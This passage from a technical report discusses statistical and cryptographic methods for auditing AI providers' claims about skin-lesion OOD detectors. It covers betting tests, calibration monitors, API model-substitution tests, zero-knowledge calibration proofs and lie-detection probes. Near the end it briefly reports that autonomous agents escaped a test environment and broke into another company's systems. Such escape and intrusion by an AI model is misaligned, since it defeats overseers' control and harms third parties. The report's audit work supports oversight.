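They set the bet to zero if this is negative and cap it at $1/(2\epsilon)$. The formula is an approximation that produces cautious bets. With a true rate of 10% and perfect estimates, it gives a bet of 0.54, which leads to an alert after about 180 images.

### The outlier-detection experiment

Timans and colleagues tested the method on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the outliers and entropy as the detector score. They monitored the *total error rate*, which counts both false alarms and misses, and set both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ to 10%. Each stream had 1,500 steps, and they repeated each experiment 50 times for about a hundred possible thresholds.

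In one stream, the share of outliers rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. With one label per step, alerts came on average 349 to 563 steps after the true error rate passed 10%, depending on how much of the past the monitor used. No threshold produced a false alert. A simpler monitor, which raised an alert when the average of the last 50 errors exceeded 10%, took only 77 steps, but its false-alert rate was above the permitted 10% for 71% of the thresholds.

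When the stream switched entirely to outliers near the start, the delay was about 90 steps. Nearly all of this delay fell within the first 100 steps, when the monitor collected data without testing. In a stream with no outliers, the monitor again raised no false alerts.

Labelling more inputs per step shortens the delay but doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of labels needed. With 50 labels per step and a window of 50 steps, the average delay in the gradual stream fell from 349 steps to 131, but those 131 steps still required about 6,550 labels.

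The total error rate is a poor choice for auditing a provider's claims. If 1% of a clinic's images are out-of-distribution, a detector that never flags anything has a total error rate of 1% and passes a 10% limit. An auditor should run one betting test for false alarms on in-distribution images and another for misses on out-of-distribution images. The test for misses will be slow because labelled out-of-distribution images are rare.

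### Quiet periods and problems with labels

A long period in which the claim is true can delay a later alert, because the auditor's wealth shrinks during that time. With a constant bet of 1.05 and a true rate of 5%, wealth falls to about 0.0002 after 500 images. If the rate then doubles, the monitor needs about 550 more images to reach 20, instead of the 145 it would need from its starting wealth. Betting less while the claim is true reduces this loss.

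The guarantee also applies to each threshold separately. It covers an auditor who tests the provider's one fixed threshold, but not someone who monitors a hundred thresholds and picks one that has raised no alert.

The basic method assumes that each label arrives before the next step, but in a clinic labels can take much longer. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of deployed clinical AI, reports that labels for a widely used sepsis predictor typically take days to weeks because they depend on coding or chart review. If a skin clinic gets 20 labelled in-distribution images a week and each label takes six weeks to arrive, collecting the 145 labelled images in the example takes about 13 weeks.

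Missing labels are a bigger problem when they are not missing at random. Suppose the detector's false alarm rate is 5%, as claimed, but doctors confirm the diagnosis twice as often for flagged lesions as for others. About 9.5% of the labelled lesions will be flagged, and the monitor will probably reject the true claim after a few hundred labels. Selecting lesions for labelling at random, or using importance sampling, avoids this.

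*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) lists monitors designed for scarce labels. Some accept delayed labels, some combine true labels with synthetic ones, and some send selected inputs to experts for labeling. Others use no production labels. For example, *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) monitors models that update themselves, using the model's uncertainty in place of observed errors. Like other label-free methods, it depends on how uncertainty relates to error, and Balachandran's two-world result applies to it.

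### From refuting a claim to supporting it

The provider's claim may be false even if there is no alert, since the auditor may have too few labels or have bet badly. If conditions are stable, the auditor can also bet the other way, with factors of $1 + b_i(\epsilon - z_i)$. Wealth then grows when errors are rarer than permitted, and reaching $1/\delta$ is evidence that the rate is below $\epsilon$. With a true false alarm rate of 2% and a limit of 5%, reaching that threshold takes about 250 labelled in-distribution images. Timans and colleagues stress that such assurances will hold in the future only if the input distribution doesn't change.

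Providers can use similar mathematics to control misses. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) proposes a system that adjusts its threshold as experts label incoming inputs. Its "false positive rate" is a miss rate. A successor, *ASAT* (2025), also updates the scoring formula and gives confidence bounds on the miss rate that hold at all times. *ASAT* covers only semantic shift, and its bounds assume correct expert labels and a stable stream. A clinic that bought a new camera would need to detect the change and restart the procedure.

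### Monitoring whether probabilities stay calibrated

The tests above monitor error rates. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, introduces PITMonitor, which watches for changes in the calibration of stated probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Convert each outcome into its position in the predicted distribution, a number from 0 to 1 called the *probability integral transform*. An outcome at the predicted median gives 0.5.
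2. Compute this number's conformal p-value, using all the numbers seen so far as the reference set. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Bet that the next p-value will fall where earlier ones were common. Let $g_t$ be the payoff, which averages 1 if nothing has changed.
4. Update the wealth, starting from $M_0 = 0$, and raise an alert when it reaches $1/\delta$:

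$$M_t = g_t\left(M_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t(t+1)}\right)$$

The added term spreads the initial stake over every possible start date, because nobody knows when a change will occur. Later dates get smaller shares, so a bet that starts at the 2,500th input must grow by a factor of about 125 million to trigger an alert by itself at $\delta = 0.05$.

PITMonitor detects only changes in calibration. It will raise no alert for a detector whose 80% predictions have always been correct 60% of the time, but it may raise one when a detector's calibration improves. The auditor therefore also needs a reliability diagram to check calibration at the start of monitoring.

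Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams from a regression problem, each with 2,500 inputs before a change and 2,500 after. It raised a false alert in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in all the others. The table compares its average delay, in inputs, with that of ADWIN, an established drift detector.

| Change | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
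| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Local, spreading in three steps | 1,919 | 115 |

PITMonitor was very slow to respond to local drift because the early steps affected only some inputs and barely changed the overall distribution. In a skin clinic, a detector's probabilities could become wrong for one lesion type long before an alert. ADWIN was faster in every case and raised false alerts in only 0.9% of streams, but it has no guarantee over an unlimited period, and a 2,500-input test can't show how much that matters.

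Farran also warns that a change after a long stable period may never trigger an alert. The monitor ranks each input against earlier ones, which gradually come to include inputs from after the change, so the evidence of the change weakens. Applying the method to out-of-distribution probabilities would also require the transform to spread the labels out at random, because each label has only two possible values.

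### Separating a change in level from a change in meaning

If more unfamiliar images start arriving at a clinic, a detector's probabilities become too low even if its scores are as informative as before. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) presents a monitor for credit-risk models that separates this problem from a decline in how informative the scores are. Xu applies it to mortgage prepayments rather than defaults. A fall in interest rates can make many more borrowers repay early without changing which of them are most likely to do so.

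Let $\theta_i$ be the log-odds that the model states for loan $i$. Xu assumes that the true probability of prepayment is

$$\Pr[Y_i = 1] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+\beta\theta_i)}}$$

where $a$ is the overall level in that month and $\beta$ is the *calibration slope*. A slope of 1 means that differences in stated log-odds are the right size, and a smaller slope means that they are exaggerated. Xu's test takes the number of prepayments in a month as given and asks only which loans they were. For a single prepayment, the probability that it was loan $i$ is

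$$\frac{e^{a+\beta\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{a+\beta\theta_j}} = \frac{e^{\beta\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\theta_j}}$$

The level $a$ cancels. Suppose three loans have stated probabilities of 50%, 20% and 5%, and exactly one prepays. If the slope is 1, the probability that it was the first loan is 77%, whether prepayments are common or rare that month. If the slope is 0.5, the probability is 58%.

Each month, Xu calculates a likelihood ratio comparing an unacceptably low slope with the lowest acceptable one. He multiplies the monthly ratios together and raises an alert when the product reaches 20. If his logistic model holds, the chance of ever raising a false alert is at most 5%, however much the level changes.

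He applied this to Freddie Mac mortgage data, holding back 2016 to 2025 as a final test. A separate monitor for the overall level first raised an alert in January 2018, for both a model retrained every year and one frozen in 2015. The slope test raised no alerts for either model. A more sensitive rule, which looks for any change in slope, signaled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018, but it guarantees only that a false alert will take, on average, at least 20 months from the start of monitoring.

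The method could help an auditor of an out-of-distribution detector tell an increase in familiar kinds of outlier from scores that have become less informative. If the base rate rises but the kinds of unfamiliar input stay the same, every image's log-odds rise by the same constant under Bayes' rule, which changes only $a$. But Xu ignores months with fewer than five events, and his monthly samples contained 20,000 loans with known outcomes. In a simulation with 4,000 loans a month, a related version of the test took a median of 45 months to detect a fall in slope from 1 to 0.55.

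Like a reliability diagram, both monitors can miss errors that cancel out across groups. In *Bet on Features*, Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026) audit a forecaster using only its forecasts, the outcomes and other information the auditor can observe. On sales data from a chain of shops, tests that ignored context rarely rejected forecasts near the middle of the range, but tests that allowed different bets on Saturdays and during promotions detected clear miscalibration. An auditor of a skin-lesion detector could likewise allow separate bets for phone pictures, choosing the betting rule before seeing the labels.

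### What is known about detectors in use

Published observations of live out-of-distribution detectors are scarce. One comes from a Mayo Clinic laboratory that uses a neural network to look for leukaemia cells remaining after treatment. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that compresses and then reconstructs each sample's measurements. It flags a sample if the reconstruction error is more than three standard deviations from the training average.

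From May to November 2024, the detector flagged 26 of 874 samples, or 2.97%. Staff investigated these samples and found that most had very many leukaemia cells or came from patients with other cancers. Both are plausible out-of-distribution inputs for a network trained to find small remnants of one disease. The results suggest that many of the flags were useful, but they don't give a miss rate, because nobody checked the accepted samples for out-of-distribution ones. Experts at the laboratory re-examine 14 randomly chosen negative cases a month, but they look for missed leukaemia, not out-of-distribution samples.

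Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested detectors on clinical scans from a deployed system that outlines the liver, but did so afterwards rather than during use. Their labels marked failed outlines, not unfamiliar scans. The best method compared the outlines drawn by five versions of the network and flagged scans on which they disagreed. It caught all 18 failures in 500 scans, but at the same threshold it flagged 12% of the good outlines from the researchers' own institution and 23% of those from elsewhere. The maximum softmax and energy scores did poorly, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.55 on their own institution's scans. Bennett and colleagues warn that a model update may require a new threshold, and therefore a new search for rare failures.

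Other live studies monitor different measures, such as the flag rate. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran a cancer detector alongside normal care and reviewed its threshold after two weeks. The patients' outcomes weren't yet known, so the researchers instead used the share of women the system would have recalled. This flag rate can't separate correct recalls from unnecessary ones. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, found few recent reports on clinical monitoring systems in operation.

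No published study appears to follow a live out-of-distribution detector and report both its false alarm rate and its miss rate over time. No study appears to check whether a live detector's stated out-of-distribution probabilities stay calibrated, either. The betting tests and calibration monitors have so far run on simulated streams and historical records, so an auditor has no published figure for how quickly a deployed detector's error rates usually change.

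## Evidence the provider could falsify, and what further access adds

The tests so far assume, without checking, that the audited model is the one the clinic uses, that the provider reports the detector's scores truthfully, and that the log of production inputs is complete. Any of these assumptions can fail without fraud. For instance, a provider might give auditors access to a test server that still runs last month's version of the model.

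Images missing from the log can substantially change the estimated detection rate. In the earlier example of a million images, the detector caught an estimated 12,000 of 16,900 out-of-distribution images, or 71%. Suppose doctors noticed and withdrew 4,000 of the 4,900 images it missed, and the provider's software deleted withdrawn images from the log. The auditor would then estimate a detection rate of about 93%. To check for missing images, the clinic can pick 750 of its submitted images at random and look them up in the log. If 0.4% of all images are missing, as in this example, the check has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

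Altered scores are harder to notice than altered flags. Doctors act on the flags, so a provider that changed them in the log would contradict the clinic's own records. But few clinics use the raw scores, and a provider could recalculate them with a better formula before handing over the log. If the clinic stores each score when it arrives, the auditor can compare the stored scores with those in the log.

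### Testing which model an API serves

Most research on hidden model changes concerns language models, because a company that sells access to one can save money by quietly serving a smaller or compressed version. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the auditor collects responses to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted reference, and tests whether both sets come from the same distribution.

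Their best test counts the positions $k$ at which two responses to a prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). If $y$ and $y'$ are reference responses and $z$ and $z'$ are API responses, the distance between the two sources is

$$\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Suppose two reference responses agree at 12 positions on average, two API responses also agree at 12, and a mixed pair agrees at 9. The distance is then $12 + 12 - 18 = 6$. If the sources were the same, any difference from zero would be due to chance. The auditor can shuffle the responses between the two groups and recompute the distance many times to see how large it gets by chance.

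With 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It had much less power against a mild reduction in numerical precision. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in 2024, and 11 of them differed from Meta's published weights. One service differed from the published model about as much as another company's model did.

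The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues needs only one API response per prompt, so its queries can look like ordinary traffic. It works as follows:

1. Send a prompt to the API and record the response.
2. Generate 100 responses to the same prompt with an authentic local copy of the model.
3. Score every response by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its tokens rank, averaging the logarithms of the ranks.
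4. Record the position of the API's score among the 100 local scores, as a number from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat this for 100 prompts and test whether the positions are spread evenly.

This uses the same reasoning as conformal p-values: if the two models are identical, every position is equally likely.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that a substitute model answered and averaged the power over all shares. Against versions compressed to 4 bits per weight, average power was between 0.39 and 0.64. Against 8-bit versions of two of the three models, it was 0.05, the same as rejecting at random 5% of the time. Hidden instructions that disabled a model's safeguards were much easier to detect, with an average power of at least 0.86.

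A detected difference can also be trivial. One commercial service left out the space at the start of each response, and Gao and colleagues' test rejected the service every time. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

### Honest differences and missing references

Honest providers choose different sampling settings, default instructions and hardware. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that tests against a single reference configuration can mistake such choices for model substitution. A live audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. Differences in numerical precision and low-level software caused the flags, and an auditor may or may not count such differences as a breach.

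Allowing for legitimate variation makes a test less sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, raised the thresholds of both earlier tests until they accepted a range of legitimate settings. With 200 requests for short responses, neither test could then detect a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model.

The paper's method measures how improbable each response is under the claimed model. It first adjusts the sampling temperature to account for settings that affect all responses, then counts the responses that remain very improbable. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of responses came from a substitute model, its power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 test settings, but it was zero in one where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

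These tests need something authentic to compare with. Zhu and colleagues' test and *API-TAIL* require the claimed model's weights, so they work only for models with published weights. Gao and colleagues' test can instead use responses the auditor saved earlier from the same API, but this shows only whether the service has changed. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the developer's official API, which the auditor has to trust. It detected all 155 substitutions in its main test and raised no false alarms in 16 controls.

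A skin-lesion provider is unlikely to publish its weights, but its classifier normally gives the same output each time for the same image. The auditor can therefore submit identical images through their own account and the clinic's, and compare the results. The comparison should include flags and scores as well as diagnoses, because a replacement model can give the same diagnoses but different flags.

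The swaps that Kim measured changed at least 7% of decisions, and at that rate an auditor using 42 images has a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. If the provider used the other model for only a tenth of the clinic's images, the auditor would need about 430. A single changed flag wouldn't prove a swap, because rounding differences between machines can push a score across the threshold. If everything matches, the auditor has evidence that both accounts reach the same system, though that system may differ from the one in the provider's documentation.

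### Proving calibration without revealing the model

A provider can also deploy exactly the model it claims to and still mislead, by building the model to be less confident on chosen groups while keeping its accuracy the same. If the system declines to answer when confidence is low, those groups get worse service, and the provider can attribute this to genuine uncertainty. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem and proposes a defence based on *zero-knowledge proofs*.

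A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement, and a dishonest prover can't convince it of a false one. Here the hidden data are the model's weights, and the statement is that the model's confidence is well calibrated on the auditor's images:

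1. The provider *commits* to the model, which fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The auditor supplies labelled reference images.
3. The provider proves that the committed model produced the prediction and confidence for each image.
4. The provider sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and adds up the confidence and the correct answers in each bin, all in encrypted form.
5. The provider proves that the gap between average confidence and accuracy is below a public threshold in every bin.

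The auditor learns only whether the model passed. The table shows how lowering the model's confidence for one group affected the expected calibration error (ECE) in five tests. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in each test, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

| Data | Share of inputs in the affected group | ECE before | ECE after | Gap in the affected bin | Proof time per input |
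|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated points | 5.3% | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.37 | 0.033 s |
| Credit records | 2.2% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 | 0.42 s |
| Income records | 8.4% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.73 s |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 1.0% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 | up to 333 s |
| Photographs of faces | 22.9% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 | 333 s |

The CIFAR-100 result probably overstates how visible a small group is in the ECE. Changing the confidence of 1% of predictions can move the ECE by at most 2 percentage points, but it rose by almost 12. Either the confidence of other images also changed, or the affected group made up more than the stated 1% of the test data. The protocol checks the gap in the affected bin, which is a better signal.

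The proofs are practical for small models, where 1,000 reference inputs take 33 seconds at 0.033 seconds per input. At 333 seconds per input, the same number would take almost four days, and the two parties would exchange about 1.3 terabytes of data. The times for image models are estimates. All the benchmarks ran on a laptop, so a provider with better hardware could be faster.

The defence fails if the reference set doesn't include the affected group. For example, a provider could lower confidence on phone pictures and still truthfully prove good calibration on an auditor's dermatoscope images. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the affected group's inputs from the reference set, detection got worse on every dataset. The provider could also supply the reference set itself and keep it secret, but the auditor would then have to trust that it was representative.

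A failed check doesn't prove bad intent either. Ordinary models are often miscalibrated, and Rabanser and colleagues treat failure as a reason to investigate further. They tested their approach on confidence calibration. It should also work for an out-of-distribution detector's false alarm rate, since counting flags is simpler than computing calibration errors, but they did not test this.

### Tying the proof to production

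A proof about reference images covers the model that the provider committed to. To show that the clinic receives answers from the same model, the provider would have to prove its production answers against the same commitment. Proving takes several minutes per image, so few providers would do this.

Researchers are trying to make such proofs cheaper by checking only a random part of each computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) has the provider commit to the intermediate results at the boundaries between a language model's layers, and then prove a few randomly chosen parts. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, samples smaller pieces and works with the model as the provider actually runs it, instead of a simplified version made for the proof. If a share $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, $k$ random checks all miss it with probability

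$$(1-\sigma)^k$$

Song reports that generating a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. But with the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Reducing the share it could skip to 10% raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. A provider could instead run the model on chips that certify what software they run, but the auditor would then have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware.

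In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the provider commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test inputs, so the provider can't adapt the model to the test. Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations that the system covers. An auditor without cryptographic tools can still ask the provider to freeze the model version before sharing any test images.

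### Checking a few evaluations out of many

Cryptographic proofs don't reduce the work of labelling images. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how an auditor can let the provider do most of that work without trusting the provider. The provider evaluates a number of inputs proportional to $1/g^2$, and the auditor rechecks a number proportional to $1/g$, where $g$ is the gap between an error that the auditor must accept and one that they must reject.

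In a simple version of this method, suppose an auditor collects 2,500 images, and the provider's dermatologists report that the classifier misdiagnosed 15% of them. If the true share is 17%, at least 50 of the provider's labels must be false. After the provider has submitted all its labels, the auditor picks images at random for its own dermatologists to recheck. With about 150 rechecks, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. The auditor avoids 94% of the labelling but still has to collect all 2,500 images. Couteau and colleagues prove that the number of real images can't generally be reduced.

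The saving is smaller for rare events. Suppose the provider labels 2,000 unflagged images and reports two misses when there are ten. Only eight labels are false, so the auditor would have to recheck about 620 images for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

If the provider's and the auditor's dermatologists honestly disagree on the yes-or-no labels for a share $\rho$ of images, the protocol can reliably detect a false claim only when the claim is off by a gap $g > 2\rho$. With 1% disagreement, the gap must be more than 2 percentage points. In the example of rare misses, the gap is 0.4 points, so the two sides would have to agree on more than 99.8% of images.

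Couteau and colleagues show that the same approach can verify calibration within a bin of stated probabilities. For each bin $B$, the auditor compares

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\,\mathbf{1}\{S \in B\}\bigr] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[S\,\mathbf{1}\{S \in B\}\bigr]$$

where $Y$ is the label and $S$ the stated probability. These averages run over all images, so rare bins are expensive. If a detector flags 2% of images and the auditor wants to know whether its probabilities for those images are within 10 points of the truth, the two averages differ by only $0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.002$. The provider would have to evaluate a multiple of 250,000 images and the auditor a multiple of 500. Sampling the flagged images separately avoids most of this cost.

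Artificial images can also reduce the auditor's work. If a public program generates them from random numbers, the auditor has to generate only about $1/g$ images. The random numbers can come from a lottery drawn after the provider has fixed the model, and other auditors can then reuse the provider's evaluations.

The resulting certificate covers only the artificial images, the fixed model and the fixed evaluation rule. The protocol does not measure $\tau$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and artificial distributions assign to the same event. The overall error rate can differ by at most $\tau$ between the two distributions, but the error rate for a group that makes up a share $\beta$ of the artificial images can differ by up to $2\tau/(\beta-\tau)$. For example, if $\tau = 1\%$ and a lesion type makes up 5% of the artificial images, the error rate for that lesion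 type can differ by up to 50 percentage points.

### How much access, data and compute help

An auditor who can't get proofs can ask for more access to the model, but more queries might be just as useful. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this trade-off. They trained neural networks, called *probes*, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied three resources on a grid:

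- *Access* ranged from the model's final answer through logits or word probabilities to the values in its hidden layers.
- *Data* was the number of queries or transcripts.
- *Compute* was the number of parameters in the probe.

The first task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. The second was to detect manipulated answers, where a developer responds to a query with the model's output for a different input. The third was to detect lies by four large language models.

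| Task | More access | More data | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a group gap | error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting manipulated answers | AUROC rises by 0.08 with logits, 0.06 with the last hidden layer and 0.05 with the first | helps up to about 100 queries per model | rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the hidden layer nearest the output, and by at most 0.01 with each further layer | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and by 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with the most data |

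Queries mattered more than internal access for measuring the group gap. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone. Internal access mattered more for detecting manipulated answers, which are plausible outputs of the real model. Probes given only the final answer had an AUROC of about 0.50, roughly chance, regardless of the number of queries.

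For lie detection, more training data could partly make up for less access to the model. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to hidden layers had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for probes trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer. But even the probes with the most data and access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had. More access or data sometimes worsened results on these other kinds, possibly because the probes learned details specific to the training lies.

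The first two tasks used small classifiers with five input features, so the exact numbers may not apply to commercial systems. Goyal and colleagues also trained the probes on examples whose correct answers they knew. Another audit method might do better with the same resources.

None of the tasks involved out-of-distribution detectors, so applying the results to them is an inference. A false alarm rate is an average of outputs, as are the two quantities compared in the group gap, so more reference images would probably help an auditor more than access to hidden layers. Checking whether a reported score belongs to the submitted image is closer to the manipulation task, so internal access might be worth negotiating for. The MixDiff results suggest that internal access helps less with finding missed images, since the method did almost as well with class probabilities as with the network's features.

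Internal access also gives the provider more data to falsify. In the manipulation task, the hidden-layer values were genuine but came from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues argue that inventing consistent values for many layers is harder than changing a final answer, but they didn't test probes against a developer who tried to invent such values.

### Access in practice and in law

Companies resist giving auditors more access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues describe how limited an investigation can be even after a serious incident. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main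 model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

According to Goyal and colleagues, the incident also didn't trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The law requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk.

Goyal and colleagues cite three laws that require audits or related assessments: a New York City law on automated hiring tools, a California law on companion chatbots and children's safety, and the European Union's Digital Services Act. They also cite H.R. 9925, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 that would require audits of frontier AI companies. None of these is specifically about out-of-distribution detectors or medical classifiers, so an outside auditor of a skin-lesion system probably depends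 on whatever access the provider grants voluntarily or the clinic has secured in its contract.
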